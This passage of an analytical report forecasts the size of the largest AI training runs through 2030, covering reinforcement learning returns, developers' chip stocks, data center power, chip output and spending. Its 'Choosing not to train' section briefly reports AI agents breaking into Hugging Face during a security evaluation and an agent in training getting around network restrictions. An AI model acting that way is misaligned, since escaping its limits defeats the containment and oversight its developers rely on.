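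A 5.5-fold increase is little more than a year of growth on trend, so runs could still get bigger, but this argument suggests that they would bring less benefit. If a run became 100 times larger and all the extra compute went into reinforcement learning, that part of training would grow about 200-fold. On Ord's scale, this is a little over a third of the way to a millionfold increase, measured in orders of magnitude. Developers might still think it worthwhile, but a $200 billion cluster would be harder to justify on those grounds.

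Ord's evidence is thin for so strong a conclusion. It comes mostly from one company and versions of one mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the main o1 chart. Ord acknowledges that he couldn't check the pattern at other developers, though he argues that their similar results suggest none of them has a much better method. A new training method or better use of pretraining could also change his conclusion.

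In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again with compute that developers already had. He therefore expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". His forecast was about progress in AI systems, not the size of training runs, and he gave no FLOP figure for either year.

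Rising costs of using AI could also hold back the revenue that pays for larger training runs. In a December 2025 essay, Ord used data from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, to compare what AI agents and software engineers cost per hour of human work completed. The agents' best rates ranged from $0.40 to $40 an hour, against about $120 for a human. But on the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost about $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord called this moderate evidence that costs were rising along with ability, but warned that some of the prices used for OpenAI's models may have been too high. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in early 2026 suggests that demand has held up so far.

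A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, answers that progress would stay fast even if AI investment levelled off as a share of GDP. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years. Only the hardware gains add FLOP, though. If budgets stayed flat and developers spent the same share of them on training, the largest run would grow just over fivefold in five years.

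## How much of its compute a developer gives to one run

Published projections use different figures for the share of the world's AI computing capacity that one run would take. In its 2024 projection of the largest feasible run, Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied developer could put 26% of all AI capacity into a single run by 2030. A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that frontier runs were using about 2.5% of installed capacity while they lasted. The two figures are compatible, because the first is an assumption about what a developer could do by 2030 and the second is an estimate of what developers were doing in 2025. But unless the world's stock of AI chips grows unusually fast, runs can stay on trend until 2030 only if the share given to one run rises most of the way from 2.5% to 26%.

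The 2.5% figure looks about right for its time. xAI trained Grok-3 on at least 100,000 H100s. Based on Epoch AI's sales estimates, the world had roughly 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so training Grok-3 used about 1.5% of them.

### The share that the trend requires

Training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips, so each record run has taken a larger share of that stock. If runs grow fourfold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share grows 1.6-fold a year, or about 10.5-fold over five years, which would raise a 2.5% share to 26%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column gives the size of the largest run at the end of 2030 if developers kept the share constant. It assumes a starting run of 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 and no change in run length.

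| Growth in world capacity per year | Share needed in 2030 if runs grow 4-fold | Share needed if runs grow 4.5-fold | Largest run in 2030 at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 40% | 72% | 5e28 FLOP |
| 2.5-fold | 26% | 47% | 8e28 FLOP |
| 3.3-fold | 7% | 12% | 4e29 FLOP |

The 2.3-fold rate comes from *AI in 2030*. The 3.3-fold rate comes from *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, in which Emberson measured growth in installed capacity since 2022. That period includes the 2023 surge in chip sales, and sales have since grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the growth rate in the bottom row is probably too high for the rest of the decade.

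In the middle row, about a third of the growth in training compute (on a logarithmic scale) comes from putting a larger share of chips into one run rather than from having more chips. Epoch AI likewise noted that a 2.5% share leaves room for runs to grow faster than total capacity. Once a developer reaches the largest share it is willing to use, however, its runs can grow only as fast as its supply of chips. A 72% share would require one company to control nearly all the world's AI computing and to stop serving most of its customers, so a projection that requires that share must contain a mistake.

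The illustration is rough, partly because it compares growth in total FLOP with growth in computing speed, and a longer run adds FLOP without adding chips. Epoch AI attributed about a third of the growth in FLOP since 2018 to longer runs. If runs kept lengthening by 15% a year, the 26% in the middle row would fall to 13%. If they have settled at around two months, it would stay at 26%.

However, a run takes a larger share of a developer's chips if utilization is lower than projected. Most projections assume that chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, and at 10% a run would need four times as many chips. When Denain and Wu estimated the cost of two Chinese developers' training runs, they assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining and only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Those developers used a version of the H100 with slower memory and links, so American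 companies may achieve higher utilization.

### The largest known runs

As of July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. That number is uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions other estimates closer to 1e26 and a claim, which it calls dubious, that xAI had completed a 1e27 run.

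Estimates for other closed models are even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, took 1.5e26 FLOP to train, and labels the figure "Speculative". It based its range of 5e25 to 2e26 on the size of an earlier, smaller Claude model and the compute used for competitors' models of the same generation.

GPT-5 is the clearest break with the trend of hundredfold increases in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

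Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found techniques that let developers gain at least as much from tripling the small amount of post-training compute as from tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get an equally good model. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result while cutting pretraining to $20 million. It warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

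New post-training methods let OpenAI use less compute for GPT-5, and Epoch AI thinks it didn't apply them to a model the size of GPT-4.5 because it lacked time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more compute per attempt, the training problems take months to design, and each change of method needs testing. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and the public had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result. Its total spending on research compute was still projected to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

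Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the trend for the very largest runs was growth of about fivefold a year. The largest runs didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat competitors on benchmarks.

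The most specific evidence for 2026 is a statement by Anthropic, quoted by the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, that its frontier models mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP, and "in many cases they used considerably less". According to a clarification on X, the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026. The largest, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 could have too.

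Even with that exception, the statement is surprising, because more than three years after GPT-4, a model at 1e26 FLOP has five times GPT-4's training compute and a fifth of Grok 4's. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that developers would have released about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That number looks high if a leading developer keeps most of its releases at or below 1e26 FLOP, though other companies could make up the difference.

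### How fast runs would have to grow from here

Going from 5e26 to 2e29 FLOP is a 400-fold increase. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a developer has five and a half years to achieve it, which requires growth of about threefold a year. The required growth rate rises the longer developers go without training a run larger than the current record.

| Starting point | Growth per year to reach 1e29 by the end of 2030 | Growth per year to reach 2e29 |
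|---|---|---|
| 5e26 in July 2025 | 2.6-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 1e27 at the end of 2026 | 3.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 5e26 still the record at the end of 2026 | 3.8-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 1e27 in mid-2027 | 3.7-fold | 4.5-fold |

The last row follows a guess by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a new 1e27 pretraining run until 2027.

Growth of 4.5-fold a year would have a precedent, since Epoch AI estimates the average since 2020 at about fivefold, with a range of four to six. However, developers would have to sustain it for four years, after a year and a half with no known growth. If the largest run had quadrupled in size every year since Grok 4, it would be about 4e27 FLOP at the end of 2026. If it is still 5e26 FLOP, it is an eighth of that size, which puts it a year and a half behind the quadrupling trend.

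### Who has the chips

Developers could have trained much larger models than these with the chips they had by late 2025. Epoch AI estimated the total computing power that five American developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of that year. The last two columns of the table combine those estimates with a world total of 16 million working H100-equivalents, and assume that a developer put its entire stock into one run for 100 days at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization.

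| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world's working stock | One run on the whole stock for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 1.2e28 FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 1.1e28 FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 8e27 FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 7e27 FLOP |
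| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 4e27 FLOP |

The OpenAI row is the most reliable, because OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into a number of chips by assuming that what OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters before the chips came into use. It also allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other overhead, which would mean the company has fewer chips. As a check, it estimates the number separately from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 and gets 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

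The evidence for the other rows is weaker. Anthropic's figure comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. For Google and Meta, it is hard to divide the parent company's chips between its AI lab and everything else. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which sells access to Gemini as well as renting out chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that its intervals involve some guesswork.

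The five developers together had about 38% of the working stock, or about half if chips take two quarters to install instead of one. No single developer had half of the 26% that the 2024 ceiling gives to one run. A run using 2.5% of the world's chips would have needed 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 23% of OpenAI's. To reach 26%, a developer would need roughly half the world's AI computing and would have to put half of that into one run. Developers may get closer to that, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

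### Why developers spread their compute

At the start of 2025, chips were still scarce enough to explain the small runs. You's estimate for Transformer was that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs then and that a 1e27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible". By December, the same 200,000 chips would have been about 11% of OpenAI's stock. OpenAI has not announced a run of that size since.

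Experiments are one of the uses that compete with a large run for compute, because a developer tests training recipes at smaller scale before committing to one. In the comparison by Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent the smallest share of its research compute budget on final runs, about $500 million of $5 billion in 2024. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, spent 22.6% and 12.3% on final runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models.

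Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. The percentages also understate the final runs' share of total FLOP, because a dollar spent on a final run buys more FLOP than a dollar spent on experiments. Engineers keep the chips in a final run busy, while experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging.

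Anthropic's spending suggests a similar pattern. Epoch AI cites a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. At about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, close to Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, a 1e26 FLOP run at 40% utilization would cost $70 million to $140 million, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. That is 2% to 3% of the year's training spending. At 20% utilization, the share would still be under 7%.

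Reinforcement learning is another reason for small runs, though it may be temporary. As Ord pointed out, developers could scale it cheaply only while it was a tiny part of training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training soon makes up most of training, and each further tripling nearly triples the total cost. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought this pace could last not much more than a year.

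Training runs compete with customers for the same chips. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each made up about a third of AI's power demand in 2025. Demand has since risen sharply, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. That year xAI, the company with the largest known training run, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. On the usual assumptions, Colossus 1 could complete a training run of about 2e27 FLOP in 100 days, four times the size of Grok 4. At that rent, xAI would receive up to $4 billion for 100 days of the capacity it is renting out at the two sites.

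### Choosing not to train

In 2026 developers also delayed some runs on purpose. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused the reinforcement learning meant for upcoming releases for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The delays followed a July security evaluation during which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

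OpenAI went further in late September. After an agent in a training run got around network restrictions, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that OpenAI also withdrew a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, days before its planned October launch because it had failed internal safety tests.

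None of the 2024 projections allowed for a company stopping its own run because it doesn't trust the model. In 2025 Epoch AI named tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend. A company's own decision to stop is different from both, and it can halt a run within a day.

Short pauses hardly change the 2030 projection. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a two-week delay makes it about 5% smaller on any given date, a six-month delay halves it, and a one-year delay cuts it to a quarter. Chip deliveries also continue during a pause, so the developer has more chips when it resumes. A pause would lower the 2030 figure substantially if it were still in force then, or if it kept the developer from doing the intermediate runs it needs before attempting a much larger one.

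Several chief executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, publicly called for slower frontier development in September 2026. Donald Trump rejected the idea, arguing that it would give Chinese companies an advantage. Six companies then signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with the White House.

OpenAI later proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, as a common yardstick for such efforts. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman hopes developers can agree on common limits. A limit on perplexity would restrict the compute used in training only indirectly. Better algorithms would let a developer reach the limit with fewer FLOP, and the largest run might still grow because the limit wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture.

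backslashN sees a related problem with limits on compute. Many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring the few clusters big enough to train dangerous models, and if frontier models need only 1e26 FLOP, many more clusters are big enough. The same fact weakens the commercial case for huge runs. A developer that can lead the field with 1e26 has less reason to spend a thousand times that on one model.

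### Whether the dip is temporary

Epoch AI expects runs to return to the old trend, though perhaps not for long. Once post-training has caught up with pretraining, developers can no longer get large gains from a small part of the budget, and by then they will have more chips. Epoch wrote that training compute "could come back with a vengeance" because infrastructure kept growing while runs didn't. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly argued in a post quoted by Transformer that scaling pretraining would become worthwhile again once reasoning reached the same diminishing returns.

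If OpenAI's computing quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it will end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents. A fifth of those, working for 100 days, would complete nearly 1e28 FLOP. A run of that size in 2027 would return the largest run to its trend of fourfold annual growth in a single step. It would use only about 5% of a year's compute, roughly what a company uses if it gives half its compute to research and a tenth of that to final runs.

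Data centers are also becoming large enough for bigger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which makes it easier to train more capable models. But developers can equally use a large site to serve customers, as Anthropic now does with Colossus 1.

OpenAI's perplexity figures are weak evidence that pretraining has resumed. On thezvi's reading, perplexity barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for an unreleased OpenAI model. More compute could explain this pattern, but so could better data or algorithms. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

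The prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 is a weak test of the trend. GPT-4.5 took roughly 2e26 FLOP, so a successor could use more than that and still be nearly 20 times smaller than the 4e27 FLOP that fourfold annual growth implies for the end of 2026.

The evidence on capacity strongly supports a rebound, but the public has almost no information about how developers used that capacity. If each leading developer published the total FLOP of its largest run of the year, released or not, and the date it finished, that would settle most of the question. The developer would also have to say whether the total includes the attempts generated during reinforcement learning, and whether it includes the compute for any larger model that wrote the training data. Otherwise, a small model trained on a big model's output could appear to have used far less compute than it did. Anthropic's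 statement covers reinforcement learning but leaves out the models that matter most here, and OpenAI's perplexity figures don't give compute.

Denain and Wu hope that stock market listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will reveal more. According to AI Central, Anthropic's filing, which leaked in September 2026, lists $7.33 billion in infrastructure spending for 2025. A total like that sets an upper bound on the largest run, but it doesn't show whether the developer did one run of 5e27 FLOP or fifty runs of 1e26.

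## Sites and chip output since 2024, set against the assumptions

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how far sites, power and chips would limit training runs by 2030, when the largest AI data center held about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Since then, national power forecasts and chip output have both exceeded Epoch's assumptions. The largest single site has passed the bottom of Epoch's range for 2030, but the top of that range is still about twice the size of any site Epoch tracks. A gigawatt also costs more than Epoch assumed, so a 2e29 FLOP run would be more expensive than it expected.

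### Single sites

In 2024, Epoch expected the largest campus of 2030 to have 1 to 5 GW of power, including cooling and other overhead. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had about 1,037 MW of IT power (power for computing hardware alone) in November 2026. To estimate total power, Epoch by default multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the big cloud companies' sites and by 1.4 for others, which puts New Carlisle at about 1.2 GW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which held the record in September, has 946 MW of IT power, or 1.3 GW in total with the higher multiplier. Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so it is uncertain which site is larger.

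The seven-month doubling that Epoch AI found in the record for computing capacity amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year. The fit uses only ten successive records from about five sites, and when Epoch varied the data at random to reflect its uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found that the record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Both rates are fast by past standards, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months.

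The record sites get about 40% more computing from each watt every year, calculated by dividing their growth in computing by their growth in power. Epoch also estimates that the efficiency of AI hardware in general improves by roughly 40% a year. Its 2024 estimate assumed 28%, which was too low.

If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 946 MW, it would reach 5 GW in about two years, in the autumn of 2028, and 22 GW by mid-2030. Epoch AI expected all of Northern Virginia to have less than half of that 22 GW. The sites companies are building fall short of this trend. The table compares the record holders Epoch projects with a ten-month doubling from New Carlisle's level in October 2026.

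| Date | Record site | IT power | Total with overhead | IT power on the ten-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,531 MW | 2.1 GW | 1,400 MW |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 1,676 MW | 2.0 GW | 2,800 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW | 3,300 MW |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW | 3,800 MW |

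From October 2026 to May 2028, the projected record doubles about every 17 months. At that slower pace, a site would reach 5 GW, including overhead, in the second half of 2029. That is near the top of Epoch's 2024 range, and it would require someone to start a site that isn't on the list.

The list may overstate the slowdown. Epoch adds a planned data center only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. It also found in late 2025 that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less, so the largest data centers of 2029 and 2030 may not be under construction yet. OpenAI's planned 3.2 GW site in Georgia, for example, would be larger than any of the five biggest sites in Epoch's ranking.

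Forecasts should count only a fraction of the power in plans that haven't reached construction. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects companies to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that the industry will use about 25% of the planned power. This is probably a little low because it leaves out sites that reach only part of their planned power, but even at twice that rate, half of the planned power would go unused.

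Stargate also shows how a plan for a single huge site can change. The 5 GW campus that the press reported in 2024 became a $500 billion program run by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, which Epoch expects to exceed 9 GW across seven US sites by 2029. The largest site, in New Mexico, should have 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028. OpenAI is therefore on course to get more power than the 2024 report suggested, but with less of it in any one place, so it could use all of it for one run only by linking distant sites.

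### How much computing the sites hold

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. It then expected the size of the largest site to return to trend, with a site in Cedar Rapids reaching 3.5 million in November 2027 and Hyperion reaching 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch later projected that Colossus 2's power capacity would grow by more than half by February 2027, so the pause may not happen. If SpaceXAI fills the new space with the same mix of chips, Colossus 2 will hold about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the trend.

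A run using all of Hyperion would complete about 2.6e28 FLOP in 100 days, on the usual assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. That is roughly four times as large as 2028's largest run would be on a path to 1e29 FLOP in 2030. In six months, Hyperion could complete nearly 5e28 FLOP. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would need 16 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Hyperion's capacity.

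Sites with similar power can differ greatly in computing capacity. Epoch projects that Amazon's New Carlisle site will have more IT power than Meta's Hyperion in early 2028 but only 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Including overhead, Hyperion would need about 540 W per H100-equivalent and New Carlisle about 1,360 W. The efficiency trend in the 2024 report implies about 630 W for 2028, so Hyperion would need less power than the trend and New Carlisle more than twice as much. Epoch derives most of these figures from a site's power and the kind of chips its owner usually buys, so actual efficiency may be better or worse. Still, power alone would be a poor guide to how large a run some sites can host.

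Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, so a record site doesn't necessarily mean a record run. Its database is also incomplete. The first version, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, covered about 15% of the world's AI computing in 13 US sites. By September 2026 it covered 44% in 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. Epoch looks for the biggest sites first, so it has probably missed few record holders in the US, though it says it may have missed a large one abroad.

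The 2024 power estimate left out sites outside the US. OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates should hold 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, more than New Carlisle. Epoch warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf. China is far behind. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

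### Power across the country

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI data centers in the US would have 30 GW of power capacity by 2030. By the last quarter of 2025, AI data centers worldwide already had about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI. If half of that capacity was in the US, the share that Epoch AI and EPRI assumed in 2025, the country had about 15 GW. It would have had 6.5 GW at the 47% annual growth that Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

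The worldwide figure of 30 GW also helps explain why The Decoder's world total of over 10 GW implied only 700 W per H100-equivalent. Epoch has since found that processors use about 40% of the power in AI data centers, which would be 12 GW of the 30 GW, so The Decoder's figure probably covered only the chips. With everything included, the chips bought worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 1,500 W per H100-equivalent, not far below the 1,700 W of the H100 itself. That average includes many older chips.

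EPRI's estimate of AI's present power use is lower than Epoch's. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (EPRI, 2026) attributes 15% to 25% of data center electricity to AI and estimates that US data centers used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, which implies an average of 3 to 5.5 GW for AI. Part of the gap arises because EPRI measures electricity used while Epoch measures capacity, and because AI grew a great deal during 2025. These differences may not explain the whole gap, so the starting point of any US forecast is uncertain by about a factor of two.

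EPRI has sharply raised its outlook for 2030. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios based on state-level data on operating, unfinished and announced data centers. The scenarios differ in how many projects are finished by 2030.

- **Low:** most of those under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. Data centers use 9% of US electricity.
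- **Medium:** all of those under construction, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. Data centers use 13%.
- **High:** all of those under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning. Data centers use 17%.

EPRI's new scenarios range from 380 to 790 TWh, about 60% above its 2024 scenarios, which Epoch used in its own estimate. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge in projects over the previous 18 months. The low scenario implies growth of about 13% a year from 2024 levels, the medium 21% and the high 27%. Epoch's central assumption in 2024 was that total capacity would grow 15% a year, close to EPRI's current low case.

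EPRI's numbers are scenarios for what companies will build, so they have the same weakness as the forecasts Epoch used in 2024. They could be too low if developers pay to get around the queues, or too high because power plants, transmission lines and substations often take many years to build, while data centers take a few. In the high scenario, the US would have to build gas plants at more than twice the recent average rate. EPRI warns against reading announced megawatts as a forecast of peak demand, because new sites fill up over several years and usually peak well below their stated maximum. Many developers are adding their own power plants, which the scenarios include without separating them from the grid.

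### Chips

Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions implied that the total computing power of chips sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Since 2024, Epoch has measured growth of 2.5-fold a year, which is in the upper half of that range. With chips getting 44% faster each year, that growth corresponds to about 74% more chips a year.

The growth rate held up well, but the world started from a higher level than the 2024 inputs suggest. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024. Adding 2 million H100s in 2024 and, at the middle growth rate, 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2025 gives about 9 million by the end of 2025. Epoch now estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million by then. The older estimate counted chips by their 16-bit speed and the newer one by their 8-bit speed, but the two agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at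 8 bits. Much of the gap arises because the 2 million covered only Nvidia's H100s, not other companies' chips.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s. In 2024, Nvidia expected to ship that many H100s over the whole year. The total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments had doubled from the previous quarter, because it shipped 65% more chips and they were more powerful on average.

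Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory still limit chip production, as Epoch AI assumed. Epoch reported in March 2026 that both had limited production in 2025, and that the supply of processor dies had not. Memory has also become the main cost of an AI chip. It made up half the production cost of Nvidia's B200 in late 2025 and nearly two-thirds of component costs across AI chips by May 2026.

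The higher cost could reflect scarcer memory or more memory on each chip, and there is good evidence for the second. The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, much faster than their computing power. Buyers seem to want chips suited to running models, which depends more on memory than on FLOP/s. If memory makers can't expand quickly enough, this preference will slow growth in FLOP/s, and the FLOP available for training would be affected first. No public figures on packaging or memory output in 2026 show whether this slowdown has begun.

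The 2.5-fold annual growth rate will be hard to sustain until 2030. If about 12 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025, as steady growth at that rate implies, chipmakers would have to sell about 470 million in 2029 to maintain it. Those chips would draw 150 to 250 GW, depending on whether efficiency improves 40% or 28% a year. Patel estimated that the world's EUV machines could support at most about 200 GW of new chips a year by 2030. Sales growth has to slow before 2030 unless AI takes nearly all of the most advanced chipmaking capacity.

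### Money

In 2024 Epoch left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that a 2e29 FLOP run might require. Companies are now spending on that scale. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft invested $413 billion in 2025, 84% more than in 2024, and that forecasters expected $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans in July. Epoch has used about $1 trillion as a rough figure for the industry's spending in 2027. According to Epoch, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

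Capacity has also become more expensive. Stargate's $500 billion for a little over 9 GW comes to about $55 billion per gigawatt, and the figures Quartz cites, over $400 billion for about 7 GW, give nearly the same price. The six-month run in the 2024 report would need about 7 GW, so its cluster would cost nearly $400 billion at these prices. Epoch estimated about $100 billion, but for the chips alone. According to Epoch AI, servers make up about 60% of the lifetime cost of a gigawatt site, which would put the hardware at around $230 billion. Epoch had expected a dollar of chips to draw twice as much power in 2030 as in 2024, which would make each gigawatt cheaper. So far the price per gigawatt has risen instead, partly because newer chips do more computing per watt and sell at a higher price.

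The largest buyers are also close to the limit of what they can pay from their own income. Capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To spend more than that, they would have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings. In August, Epoch's Campbell Hutcheson studied how Anthropic was financing its capacity and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That conclusion is more reassuring for 2027 than for a cluster that a developer would have to order around 2028.

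Spending plans also give a check on chip growth. The forecasts Quartz cites amount to spending growth of 45% to 70% in 2026. If each dollar buys about 35% more computing power every year, the computing power these four companies buy would grow 2.0- to 2.3-fold. Growth would then fall short of the recent 2.5-fold unless AI chips take a larger share of the budgets or other buyers make up the difference.

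### The 2024 calculation with 2026 values

Epoch hasn't published a new ceiling, but its 2024 formulas are simple enough to run again. The power formula subtracts 60 GW for uses other than AI from total US data center capacity in 2030, then allocates 26% of the rest to one run. EPRI's scenarios are in TWh, so the table converts them to capacity using Epoch's 2024 assumption that data centers draw about half their rated capacity on average. EPRI gives the medium scenario only as a percentage, which is equivalent to about 575 TWh. The last two columns assume 425 W per H100-equivalent, as in 2024.

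| Source of the 2030 figure | Electricity | Total capacity | Left for AI | One run | Six-month run | Two-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | about 390 TWh | 90 GW | 30 GW | 8 GW | 2e29 FLOP | 8e28 FLOP |
| EPRI, low | 380 TWh | 87 GW | 27 GW | 7 GW | 2e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| EPRI, medium | about 575 TWh | 131 GW | 71 GW | 19 GW | 5.5e29 FLOP | 1.8e29 FLOP |
| EPRI, high | 790 TWh | 180 GW | 120 GW | 31 GW | 9e29 FLOP | 3e29 FLOP |

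AI data centers may run closer to full capacity than ordinary ones, in which case they would need fewer gigawatts of capacity to use the same amount of electricity. If they draw 70% of capacity, the power for one run falls to 5, 13 or 22 GW in the three scenarios, and a six-month run could reach 1.5e29, 4e29 or 6.5e29 FLOP. The middle value, 13 GW, agrees with the 2025 projection by EPRI and Epoch of over 50 GW for AI in the US.

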